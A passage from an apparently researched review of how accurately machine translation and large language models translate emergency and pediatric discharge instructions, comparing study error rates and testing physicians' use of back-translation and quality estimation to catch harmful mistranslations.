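An average score can be a poor guide to how dangerous a translation is. The software's Chinese translations scored 4.23 for adequacy, yet half of the sections had an impactful error. A 50-word section can be accurate and complete except for one word, and if that word names a medicine or a warning sign, the severity score drops much further than the adequacy score. The scorers evidently noticed that the sense had shifted, since they gave the Chinese translations only 3.31 for meaning. Professional translations had almost identical adequacy scores in Spanish (4.70)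 and Chinese (4.72), but impactful errors in 7% and 20% of sections, though different scorers may account for some of that gap. Fluency was no better a guide, since the software scored about 3.0 in both Chinese and Vietnamese while its error rates differed by 11 percentage points.

Averages for a language also don't show whether the awkward sections of a sheet are the dangerous ones. Research on other kinds of text gives conflicting answers. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) studied machine translations that human annotators had marked for errors. Across the whole collection, more fluent translations tended to be more accurate, with a modest correlation of 0.39. But among translations of the same sentence, the relationship usually reversed. Of three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", the most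 natural-sounding one translated "issued" as "gave" and was the least accurate, while the stiffest was the most accurate.

The first result applies to a patient, who reads many different sentences in one version each, and it suggests that awkward wording is a weak sign of mistranslation. The second matters to a hospital choosing between two translations of the same sheet, because the smoother one may be less faithful. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) studied 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels and found that more fluent translations tended to be less faithful even across different passages, after allowing for paragraph length. The pattern held for human translators and Google Translate but was weaker, and often not significant, for the newer TranslateGemma. Griebel and Underwood measured fluency by how closely the grammar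 resembled that of untranslated prose and used software to score faithfulness, so the result may not hold for readers of medical instructions.

The Seattle examples give some reason to doubt even the weak warning. The unintelligible word is the easiest error to notice, but it has the mildest score among the clinically impactful errors. "Changes in poetry" is grammatical but absurd, and scores worse. The two errors in the "harms patient" category, a missing instruction and the wrong kind of tube, would be the hardest to detect. The researchers picked these few examples to illustrate the scale, so they are not evidence of a general rule. Still, omissions in particular leave no awkward wording for a reader to notice.

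The scorers found the software less fluent than the professionals in all four languages. This limits any claim that AI translations always read well, at least for this model in these languages. Martos and colleagues acknowledge that the scorers could sometimes have recognized the software by its style, and if so, they may have judged its errors more harshly. Such bias could not plausibly explain the Somali results, but it may have made the Spanish translations look slightly worse than they were. Only someone who reads the language could take the less fluent wording as a warning, and the clinician usually cannot read it.

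These results apply to one company's neural model, and the clumsiness of the translations may not last. In *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)*, which introduced the option to use a language model instead, Doss (2025) wrote that language models produce "more natural and fluent translations" and suit workflows with human review. This is a vendor's description and includes no accuracy figures for medical text. If it is right, a hospital that switches models will give families more fluent instructions, and unless errors become rarer to the same degree, families will have less warning of the errors that remain.

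## Error rates in emergency department translations, 2019 to 2026

The Seattle figures come from one neural model at one children's hospital. Other researchers have run similar tests since 2019, mostly on emergency department instructions, first with Google Translate and later with successive versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Clinicians in these departments write advice for an individual patient who is about to leave, so sheets translated in advance cover only part of what that patient needs to know.

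Reported error rates have fallen since 2019, most clearly in Spanish. But the studies count errors so differently that Google Translate's error rate in Spanish is 6%, 8% or 18% depending on the paper, and the highest figure comes from the newest of the three.

### Google Translate in 2019 and 2021

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 sets of free-text emergency department instructions (647 sentences) through Google Translate. Bilingual translators translated the output back into English, and two clinicians compared the result with the original. A second translator rechecked the sentences they marked wrong, in case the back-translation had introduced the error. The clinicians judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese sentences accurate. They thought 2% of the Spanish sentences and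 8% of the Chinese sentences could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm. Because the clinicians read only English, they could judge adequacy but not fluency.

The sample was harder than average because the researchers deliberately included extra instructions that contained medication changes. In the Chinese translations, 16% of the sentences about medicines had potential for harm, twice the overall rate.

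Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate on 20 common emergency department phrases in seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers from outside health care read the translations and explained in English what they meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 94% of the Spanish ratings, 82% of the Chinese, 67.5% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian. Farsi and Armenian had only two raters each, so the Armenian figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%, but even 71% is far below the Spanish figure.

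Two of the errors differ in how easily a patient could notice them. In Armenian, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile", which is obviously wrong. In Chinese, the blood thinner Coumadin became "soybean". Patients would read that their soybean level was too high and that they should take no more soybean until the doctor had reviewed the results. This is coherent dietary advice, and a patient who followed it would keep taking a blood thinner whose level was already too high.

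The software also printed the first Farsi worksheet from left to right, which made it illegible. The first volunteer noticed at once, but a clinician who could not read Farsi might have given it to a patient.

### Typing errors and complex wording in the English

Some of these mistakes begin with the source text, the only part of the process the clinician can check. The examples below come from Khoong and colleagues, with the translations put back into English.

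| English as typed | Problem | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have a low back stain | "Strain" mistyped | A low patch on your back | A low back spot |
| Hold the kidney medicine | Everyday word in a medical sense | Keep the medicine | Keep taking the medicine |
| You were seen in the ED | Abbreviation | Correct | You came to the education department room |
| Return if you pass out | Colloquial phrase | Return if it happens outside | Return if you pass |
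| Lidocaine patches on for 12 h, off for 12 h | Run-on list of medicines | Plugged in for 12 h, turned off for 12 h | Supplement 12 h, close 12 h |

The clinicians rated the kidney error life-threatening in both languages, because "hold" meant that the patient should stop the medicine for now. They rated the back "stain" clinically nonsignificant, but it shows why typing errors do more harm in translation. Someone reading the English easily corrects "stain" to "strain" because the words look so similar. The Spanish words look nothing alike, so a correct translation of the typing error removes the clue the patient needed to correct it.

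Long sentences cause a different kind of error. One instruction was to see the primary care doctor tomorrow for refills and to seek immediate care for confusion, severe abdominal pain or vomiting. The Chinese version kept every part of the instruction but moved the symptoms to the front, so that they applied to both halves. A patient with severe abdominal pain would read that they should see the primary care doctor tomorrow for refills and also seek care immediately.

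Kurtzman, in the University of California's news report on the study, wrote that the harmful errors were "mostly due to grammar or typographical errors" in the English. The paper's counts don't support "mostly". Only 44 of the 647 English sentences had spelling or grammar anomalies, and they accounted for 4 of the 15 potentially harmful Spanish translations and 11 of the 50 Chinese ones. These sentences were riskier than the rest. In Chinese, 25% of their translations were potentially harmful, compared with about 6% of the others. But if proofreading had reduced their risk to that of the other sentences, it would have prevented about 3 of the 15 potentially harmful Spanish translations and 8 of the 50 Chinese ones.

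Of the 50 harmful Chinese translations, 29 were of sentences containing medical terms. After adjustment for other features, such sentences had 2.4 times the odds of a harmful translation. Colloquial English raised the odds almost sixfold, but that estimate is based on only ten sentences. Kurtzman gives the example of "skip a meal", which was translated into Chinese as "jump over" a meal. In Spanish, harm was linked to a reading level above eighth grade and to content about follow-up.

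Simple English helps but does not guarantee an accurate translation. Chen, Acosta and Barry (2016), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, found that an earlier version of Google Translate tended to do worse on sentences with a higher reading level. However, they tested only six sentences, and the one with the lowest fluency score in Chinese was "Take medicines the way your doctor tells you", which is at about a fourth-grade level.

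Newer software may cope better with bad English, but none of the studies isolates the effect of the English by translating the same instructions before and after correction. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, a 2024 conference poster by Khoong, still found an association between grammar anomalies and Google's errors.

### Language models from 2023 onward

In an early test on patient instructions, ChatGPT was not consistently more accurate than Google Translate. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (Rao, McGee and Seideman, May 2023) compared ChatGPT-3.5 and Google Translate on two standard handouts from a pediatric urology clinic. One professional translator per language checked all 132 sentences. ChatGPT did much better than Google Translate in Spanish (4% of sentences wrong against 18%), slightly better in Russian (36% against 42%) and worse in Vietnamese (24%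 against 11%). In both Russian and Vietnamese, ChatGPT replaced the last paragraph of the circumcision instructions with invented text, which Google Translate did not do.

The two tools also made different kinds of mistakes. Nearly half of Google's errors were problems of flow, such as unnatural word order, while nearly half of ChatGPT's were errors of meaning. ChatGPT made fewer errors in total, 84 against 93, but based on the percentages, it made about 39 errors of meaning and Google made about 26. A reader who treated awkward phrasing as a warning would have had more warnings in Google's translations.

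Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, tested the next version, ChatGPT-4.0, on 20 standardized sheets. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, ChatGPT and Google Translate both scored about as well as professionals, with what the American Academy of Pediatrics called a low rate of clinically significant errors. In Haitian Creole, evaluators found potentially significant errors in 33% of ChatGPT's translations, 23% of Google's and 8% of the professionals'. These percentages are consistent with 60 ratings for each, or three per sheet. If so, ChatGPT and Google differed by only about six ratings, which is weak evidence about which is safer.

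Khoong's group in San Francisco then returned to emergency department instructions. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate and found that both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Accuracy was lower in Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google, according to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpretation in health care. The review also reports that up to 6% of instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. Khoong's poster, which drew on 50 real sets of instructions, put Chinese accuracy at 94.6% for the GPT model and 89.5% for Google.

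The evidence is strongest for Spanish. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 20 sets of personalized pediatric instructions in August 2024. Three professional translators who had not produced any of the translations marked errors in the GPT-4o and human versions, and these errors were used to calculate quality scores out of 100. The researchers had decided in advance to consider the GPT-4o and human translations equivalent if their average scores differed by less than 5 points. The averages differed by 1.6 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.5, and the translators preferred GPT-4o's version in 52% of ratings.

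*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 real free-text instructions from a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two medical interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 on every scale. One reviewer objected to the term for "concussion" in one translation, but the team later accepted it as a regional variant. The study included no human translations for comparison, so scores this close to the maximum are hard to interpret. In Seattle, professional Spanish translations averaged only 4.69 for severity. Either Claude did better than those professionals, or the Boston texts were easier or the reviewers more lenient.

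In *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), 43 Spanish-speaking emergency patients received a translation by Claude in addition to their routine instructions, and a Spanish-speaking physician reviewed each translation within 24 hours. The physician found one clinically significant error, in which Claude had translated "driving" as *conducción*, a correct dictionary equivalent but ambiguous in context.

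*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), presented at the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine's annual meeting, has the strongest design of the recent studies. The researchers chose 53 instructions at random, left the spelling and grammar errors in, and compared GPT-4o and Google Translate with professional medical interpreters in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. Other interpreters rated all 477 translations without knowing their source. Both tools were noninferior to the professionals for adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages, using a margin of 0.5 points on a five-point scale. They were also noninferior for fluency in Chinese, but not in Spanish or Portuguese. The raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones, so even trained readers could not reliably recognize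 machine translations by their style.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short sets of instructions in three languages that get less attention: Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One hospital translator per language rated the translations. Copilot and Google Translate each made potentially harmful errors in two of the Albanian sets and one of the Portuguese sets, and ChatGPT-4 made none. The researchers used the default public versions from September 2024, so the exact model behind each name is uncertain.

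Despite the finding of "no harmful errors", ChatGPT made mistakes that could matter. The Albanian translator noted that it dropped the word "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in the instructions about bleeding in pregnancy, so a reader could not tell from the Albanian that the result concerned the baby. Google's Albanian version of the same sheet translated "dates" as "appointments", which reads just as smoothly. Abbreviations for medical conditions were a recurring problem, which ChatGPT handled better than the others by adding an explanation.

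*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, all from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets into eight languages and then back into English, and software scored how similar the meaning was to the original, from 0 to 1. Haitian Creole averaged 0.955 and Spanish 0.954. No bilingual person checked the translations, and the leaflets are polished public documents, unlike the notes clinicians type at the end of a visit.

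None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest models that people rated on discharge instructions in these studies were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, both released in 2024.

### The rates side by side

A dash means that the source gives no figure or description. "Sheet" means one complete set of instructions.

| Study | Tool | Language | Unit scored | Scored by | Wrong | Potentially harmful |
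|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate | Spanish | Sentence | Clinicians, from a human back-translation | 8% | 2% |
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate | Chinese | Sentence | Clinicians, from a human back-translation | 19% | 8% |
| Taira and colleagues | Google Translate | Spanish / Chinese | Phrase | Bilingual volunteers | 6% / 18% | – |
| Taira and colleagues | Google Translate | Farsi / Armenian | Phrase | Bilingual volunteers | 32.5% / 45% | – |
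| Rao and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | Spanish / Vietnamese / Russian | Sentence | One professional translator per language | 4% / 24% / 36% | – |
| Rao and colleagues | Google Translate | Spanish / Vietnamese / Russian | Sentence | One professional translator per language | 18% / 11% / 42% | – |
| Brewster and colleagues | ChatGPT-4.0 / Google Translate | Haitian Creole | Sheet | – | – | 33% / 23% |
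| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 / Google Translate | Spanish, Chinese | Sentence for errors, sheet for harm | – | 10% or less for both | 6% or less |
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 / Google Translate | Russian | Sentence for errors, sheet for harm | – | 11% / 20% | 6% or less |
| Ray and colleagues | GPT-4o | Spanish | Sheet | Three professional translators | 1.6 points out of 100 from human score | – |
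| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Spanish | Sheet | Two physicians and two interpreters | 1 of 100, later cleared | 0 of 100 |
| *Evaluating the Safety and Impact* | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Spanish | Sheet | Spanish-speaking physician | – | 1 of 43 |
| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 / Copilot / Google Translate | Albanian, Portuguese, Vietnamese | Sheet | One professional translator per language | – | 0 / 3 / 3 of 12 |
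| *Comparative Evaluation* | GPT-4o, Google Translate | Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese | Sheet | Medical interpreters | Noninferior for adequacy and meaning | No significant difference from humans |
| Anyaegbuna and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 | Eight languages | Leaflet | Software | Similarity of 0.92 to 0.99 | Not measured |

All the harm figures are reviewers' judgements of a text, and none counts patients who came to harm.

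The unit of measurement affects the comparison most. In 2019, 8% of sentences translated into Chinese were potentially harmful, while the later San Francisco study found potential harm in at most 6% of whole instruction sheets. The 2019 instructions had about six and a half sentences each, so if potentially harmful errors had occurred independently, about 41% of the Chinese sheets would have contained at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share was probably lower, but a fall to 6% would still be substantial.

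Studies also define errors differently, so the rise in Google Translate's Spanish error rate from 8% in 2019 to 18% in 2023 does not mean the tool got worse. Khoong's clinicians judged only whether the content was right, while Rao's translators also marked unnatural phrasing and departures from the hospital's style guide, including a switch to the 24-hour clock. Rao's translators described Google's Spanish as true to the source in meaning. Taira's volunteers came within two percentage points of Khoong's clinicians in both Spanish and Chinese, which Taira and colleagues took as a sign that community members and professionals see such translations alike. But the two groups judged different texts. The volunteers also read English and had lived in the United States for 23 years on average, so they may have guessed meanings that a newly arrived patient would miss.

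The thresholds for harm differ just as much. Khoong's clinicians rated a translation that mentioned a visit to the "education department room" as clinically nonsignificant, while Wu's translators counted an unexplained abbreviation as potentially harmful. Brewster's evaluators and Seattle's both used a cut-off of 3 or lower on a severity score, which is probably a lower threshold for harm than Khoong's.

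The handouts in the Brewster and Rao studies should have been easier to translate than free-text instructions, because standard handouts are edited and free-text instructions are not. The poor results in Haitian Creole and Russian are more worrying for that reason, and the good results in Portuguese may not hold for free-text instructions.

Several of the lowest harm rates come from small samples. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 4% for Claude's 0 harmful sheets out of 100, 12% for its 1 out of 43, and 26% for ChatGPT-4's 0 out of 12. The difference between ChatGPT-4's 0 and the other tools' 3 could easily be due to chance (P = 0.22).

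### Which improvements are established

The improvement in Spanish is well established. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well with real, personalized instructions when different teams tested them using different scales, and two comparisons with human translators found GPT-4o about as accurate. Even the Seattle study, the most cautious of the large ones, found near parity in Spanish with an ordinary neural model. The rate of rare, serious errors remains uncertain because measuring it would take thousands of instruction sheets. The evidence for Brazilian Portuguese suggests a similar improvement but is more limited.

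The studies disagree on Chinese. *Comparative Evaluation* found both tools noninferior on every scale, while Martos and colleagues found Azure's neural model inferior on every scale. The wider margin in *Comparative Evaluation* (0.5 points, against Seattle's 0.2) does not explain the difference, because Seattle's software fell about 0.9 points behind the professionals on fluency, meaning and severity and would have failed by either standard. Azure's model may simply have been worse at Chinese than GPT-4o or Google Translate. The human benchmark may also have been lower, and so easier for software to match, in *Comparative Evaluation*, which used medical interpreters. Wu and colleagues point out that interpreters train for speech and translators for written text. Only a study that tested all three tools and both kinds of professional on the same sheets could tell these explanations apart.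 The San Francisco results support the software explanation, since ChatGPT-4 had about half as many inaccurate Chinese sentences as Google Translate on the same instructions.

The results for Vietnamese are even further apart. Wu's translator found nothing harmful in 12 translations from three tools, whereas the Seattle scorers found impactful errors in 82% of the software's sheets. Wu's sheets were only 65 to 109 words long, which left less room for errors, but length alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Vietnamese translator's marks were not unusually high, with ChatGPT-4 averaging 3.69 in Vietnamese and 3.75 in Albanian. With one rater per language, a difference in how strictly raters judged harm could explain much of the disagreement.

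ChatGPT-4 scored far higher for Russian (89%) than ChatGPT-3.5 (64%), although Rao's stricter definition of an error accounts for part of the difference. Russian has plenty of digital text, so a lack of training data can't fully explain why it scores lower than Spanish.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest that models released in 2025 may have largely closed the gap in Haitian Creole that Brewster found, and the optimistic case for low-resource languages depends on their study. Their suggestion is plausible because the models are much newer, but the study can't establish it. They warn that their similarity scores may miss an invented dose or a "take" that has become "do not take", and that finding no significant difference between language groups does not prove equivalence. On a second automatic score, which compared the output with professional translations, the low-resource languages did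 worse (0.837 against 0.879). The leaflets and their translations have long been public, so the models may have seen them in training. When the researchers shuffled the sentences to test for this, most results held up, but Claude Opus 4.5's score in Tagalog fell by 6%.

Human reviews of translations into other low-resource languages have been less encouraging. Jue (2026) asked hospital translators to work out what machine translations meant without seeing the English, and they found the same faults in Amharic and Tigrinya as in Somali. The test was small, and Jue does not say which version of ChatGPT was used. Google Translate did worst in Armenian in 2021. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025) provides newer human ratings for that language, based on translations by GPT-4o.

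Optimists and sceptics sometimes agree on error rates but disagree about what clinicians should do. Khoong and Taira reported almost identical accuracy for Google Translate in Spanish and Chinese. Khoong and colleagues concluded that clinicians could use it, provided that patients also got the English text and a warning. Taira and colleagues concluded that clinicians should not rely on it and should instead give patients the English sheet, with an interpreter to read it to them and check that they have understood.

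Khoong and Taira were comparing the software with different alternatives. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English got written discharge instructions in that language. Khoong argues that the fair comparison is therefore with English-only instructions. Taira's alternative is safer while the interpreter is on the line, but the patient still goes home with a sheet in English.

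In the Spanish pilot, interviewers reached 30 patients who had received Claude's translations and 13 who had received only routine instructions. The groups understood their diagnosis, prescriptions and follow-up about equally well. The translation group better understood which symptoms meant they should return to the hospital (median 2 versus 1 on a four-point scale), but even with a translation, most of those interviewed understood these warning signs poorly. The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

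## Physicians deciding whether to hand over a translation they cannot read

Error rates help a hospital choose a translation system, but a physician at the end of a visit must decide whether this particular sheet is safe to give to this patient.

### Why clinicians use machine translation

Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022), in *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*, interviewed 20 American physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives about language barriers. Most preferred a professional interpreter and used Google Translate when they couldn't get one. A family physician described waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning for an interpreter in a rare language, then using the software "out of sheer desperation". Another typed messages back and forth with a Russian-speaking patient on a Sunday because no interpreter was available.

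The choice also depended on the stakes. Clinicians would use Google Translate to ask about pain or nausea but called an interpreter when a patient had to consent to surgery. Liability was part of the reason. A nephrologist said, "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate."

The interviews don't show how common the practice is. The paper reports that 19 of the 20 interviewees used Google Translate to check words in a language they partly knew, but also that only "a handful" had used translation systems before. The team's later experiment with 65 physicians provides better evidence, though they were not a random sample either. Of those physicians, 17% used Google Translate about once a month when writing discharge instructions, and another 14% used it more often.

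One surgeon used machine translation only for Spanish, explaining that they could tell whether the Spanish was correct but could not do this in other languages (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, a companion paper on the same interviews). This rule is sensible, but it excludes the patients with whom the surgeon has most trouble communicating.

In conversation, clinicians checked in several ways that a message had got through. They asked interpreters to repeat what they had told the patient, and became suspicious when a short sentence took two minutes to interpret. They watched the patient's face. They also used "teach-back", in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. These checks need another person in the room or on the line, and a patient may read a discharge sheet alone at home. Back-translation is the one check that carries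 over easily to written text, since anyone can paste the output into Google Translate and translate it back. Deng and colleagues doubted its reliability, citing an experiment in which back-translation made people trust a system more without helping them to identify or improve poor translations.

### The experiment with 65 physicians

In 2023, Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation and quality estimation with physicians who knew no Chinese. They used the same 28 sentences and Google Translate Chinese translations on which the earlier hit and false-alarm rates are based. The sentences came from six real sets of emergency department instructions written in San Francisco between 2016 and 2021. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and agreed on its clinical risk. They rated six translations moderately risky, two highly risky and one life-threatening.

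Each physician read the English instructions and then saw one sentence at a time with its Chinese translation. They decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5. After finishing all 28 sentences, they went through them again with help from either quality estimation (30 physicians) or back-translation (35 physicians), which the researchers had assigned at random. A decision counted as correct if the physician gave the patient an adequate translation or withheld an inadequate one.

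The researchers told participants to ignore lawsuits and regulations, and to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. A patient who did not get the translation would therefore still have heard the instructions.

### How each aid works and fails

The quality estimation software, COMET-QE, is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. It takes the English and the Chinese and produces a number between −1 and 1. Such numbers are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into three labels and showed the physicians only those. The table compares the labels with the bilingual physicians' judgements.

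| Label | Software's score | Adequate | Inadequate | Moderate risk or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning consistent with the source | Above 0.101 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning retained | 0.072 to 0.101 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning preserved | Below 0.072 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The software labeled two of the nine risky translations consistent. It gave another five, including both of the highly risky ones, the middle label, which sounds reassuring to someone who cannot see what is missing. The cut-offs between labels were also fragile. The middle label covered less than 2% of the scale, and the researchers had based the cut-offs on one bilingual physician's ratings of 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations.

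Better cut-offs would not fix the main weakness, which is that COMET-QE estimates overall quality, and a long sentence with one wrong word can still be a good translation overall. The label also doesn't show which word might be wrong.

Back-translation turns the translated text back into English so the physician can read it. In one example, a patient had lost consciousness "after getting an IV placed", which came back as "after the vein injection". The physician has to guess whether the Chinese contains the word "injection" or the software introduced it when translating back into English. If the software introduced it then, the physician may withhold a good translation.

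Translating the text back into English can also hide an error. If software back-translated Claude's ambiguous *conducción* from the Spanish pilot, it would probably produce "driving", and the physician would see a perfect match with the original English.

### Scoring a decision and its confidence

The main measure was the confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA) described earlier, which Mehandru and colleagues calculated for each physician:

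CWA = (1/S) Σₛ signₛ × cₛ/5

Here S is the number of sentences and cₛ is the physician's confidence in the decision on sentence s. The sign is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Take three invented decisions:

| Decision | Result | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an adequate translation | Right | 4 | +0.8 |
| Gives an inadequate translation | Wrong | 5 | −1.0 |
| Withholds an inadequate translation | Right | 2 | +0.4 |

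The contributions add up to 0.2, and dividing by 3 gives a CWA of about 0.07, even though two of the three decisions were right. If the physician had made the wrong decision with a confidence of 1, the CWA would have been 0.33.

The paper reports averages such as 19.6 without naming the scale, although the formula can't give a result above 1. These figures are almost certainly CWA multiplied by 100. They are very unlikely to be sums of the 28 contributions, because a sum can't exceed 28, and the standard deviation of 13.7 would put a physician one standard deviation above the 19.6 average at 33.3. A sum of 19.6 would also require an average of 0.7 per sentence, which means being right nearly all the time with high confidence, and the physicians were often wrong.

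| Group | Unaided, as reported | Aided, as reported | On the formula's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation | 11.2 | 19.6 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Back-translation | 7.9 | 8.6 | 0.079 to 0.086 |

The improvement with quality estimation was statistically significant, while the change with back-translation was not. In the aided round, the quality estimation group also scored significantly higher than the back-translation group.

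These scores are low. If every physician had always reported a confidence of 4, a score of 0.112 would correspond to 57% right decisions and 0.196 to 62%, or about one and a half more right decisions in 28. Unaided physicians did little better than they would have by handing over every translation, which would have been right 54% of the time.

The physicians also got less from the labels than they could have. If they had handed over only the sentences with the top label, they would have decided correctly on 19 of the 28 sentences, or 68%. If they had also accepted the middle label, they would have been correct on 17, or 61%, close to their estimated 62%. Many of them may have considered "most of the meaning" good enough.

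### Better decisions overall, but more dangerous errors let through

The ranking reverses for the risky translations. The paper lists seven sentences with the share of physicians in each group who decided correctly.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Back-translation | Quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
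| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

In the antibiotics example, 14 of the 30 physicians with quality estimation would have given the patient a translation that the bilingual physicians considered highly risky, compared with 2 of the 35 with back-translation. The gap is too large to be due to chance, although the researchers chose which sentences to list.

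The physicians' accuracy followed the software's labels. The life-threatening seizure translation got the lowest label, and 80% of the quality estimation group withheld it. Both highly risky translations got the middle label, and the group did much worse on them. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a later review, summarizes the result as quality estimation tools "fail to detect the most clinically severe errors". That is slightly too harsh, because the software gave its lowest label to the most severe error and failed on those one level below.

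The seizure translation also shows why back-translation can work so well. The original English recommended a "clonazepam bridge", a short course of the drug. When a person translated the Chinese literally back into English, the result included a diagnosis of "seizure of seizure" and a week of "Clonazepam-am-bridge". If Google's back-translation was similar, a physician could have rejected the Chinese translation without knowing any Chinese.

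Most physicians in both groups made the wrong decision about the sentence on ibuprofen and aspirin, so neither aid is dependable even for a short, familiar instruction.

Back-translation helped physicians catch many bad translations, but it didn't improve their overall score because they did worse with it on good ones. Physicians scored higher with quality estimation on adequate translations and with back-translation on inadequate ones. The most likely explanation is that awkward English in the back-translations made physicians suspicious of sentences whose Chinese was fine.

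The better aid therefore depends on how harmful each mistake is. CWA counts withholding a good sentence and handing over a bad one as equally harmful (k = 1 in the earlier example of 100 sentences). Few clinicians would accept that weighting for an antibiotic dose. In the experiment's scenario, the patient had already heard the instructions from an interpreter, which makes needless withholding less harmful and strengthens the case for back-translation. The case is weaker when the patient would otherwise get no explanation in their own language.

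When asked afterwards how confident they would be using their system in clinical work, physicians who had used quality estimation gave it an average of 2.6 out of 5, while those who had used back-translation gave theirs 1.6. The back-translation group had just read Google Translate's odd sentences and was apparently rating the translator, so the lower score may reflect well-founded distrust of Google Translate rather than a judgment of back-translation as a check.

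### How much the experiment can support

The researchers deliberately chose complex sentences and words with several meanings, and 13 of the 28 translations (46%) were inadequate. In Khoong's 2019 study of Google Translate, 19% of Chinese sentences were inaccurate. When errors are rarer, a check that makes people suspicious of good translations leads them to withhold more good translations for each error it catches. The experiment therefore probably overstates how useful back-translation is as a routine check, though not how well it helps people spot a dangerous sentence when there is one.

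Physicians always judged the sentences unaided first and then judged the same sentences with an aid, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. But the back-translation group also had a second look and its score hardly changed, which suggests that the second look alone did not produce the gain with quality estimation. Physicians may also have stuck to their first answers, which would make both aids look less effective than they are.

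A more serious doubt concerns the comparison between the groups. The physicians assigned to quality estimation already scored higher before they had any help, so the fair comparison is between the gains, 0.084 and 0.007. The paper reports no test of that difference. Its other tests appear to treat the two rounds as if they involved different physicians. On that assumption, the difference in gains has a standard error of about 0.046 and could be due to chance (P = 0.10). Matching each physician's two scores might give a clearer answer. As published, the evidence that back-translation caught more of the dangerous errors is stronger than the evidence that quality estimation produced better decisions overall.

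The experiment covered one language pair, and both the translations and the quality estimation model are several years old. Newer systems make fewer errors, at least in languages with plenty of training data, but their remaining errors may produce fewer absurd phrases like "seizure of seizure" that a physician would notice. A language model used for back-translation might even hide a mistranslation by replacing it with what a clinician would have meant. None of the studies here tested that possibility.

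The study measured physicians' decisions about individual sentences, not patient outcomes. Khoong, one of the researchers, told the UCSF Action Research Center that no studies had yet shown any effect of machine translation on the quality of care.

### Turning the comparison into questions

Spotting the difference that matters between two nearly identical English sentences is tiring. In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tried to make it easier by using a language model to generate questions about the original and answer them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Different answers suggest an error.

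The method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the English sentence, and a second model removes any that the sentence doesn't support.
2. A language model, Llama 3 70B in the final version, writes questions about the remaining facts, usually three or four per sentence.
3. Google Translate puts the translation back into English.
4. The model that wrote the questions answers each one from both English texts, and the software compares the answers.

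Take the earlier invented instruction, "Take one tablet twice a day with food", and its bad translation, "Take two tablets once a day with food". Assuming that the back-translation is faithful, the method might produce this:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take each time? | One | Two |
| How often should you take them? | Twice a day | Once a day |
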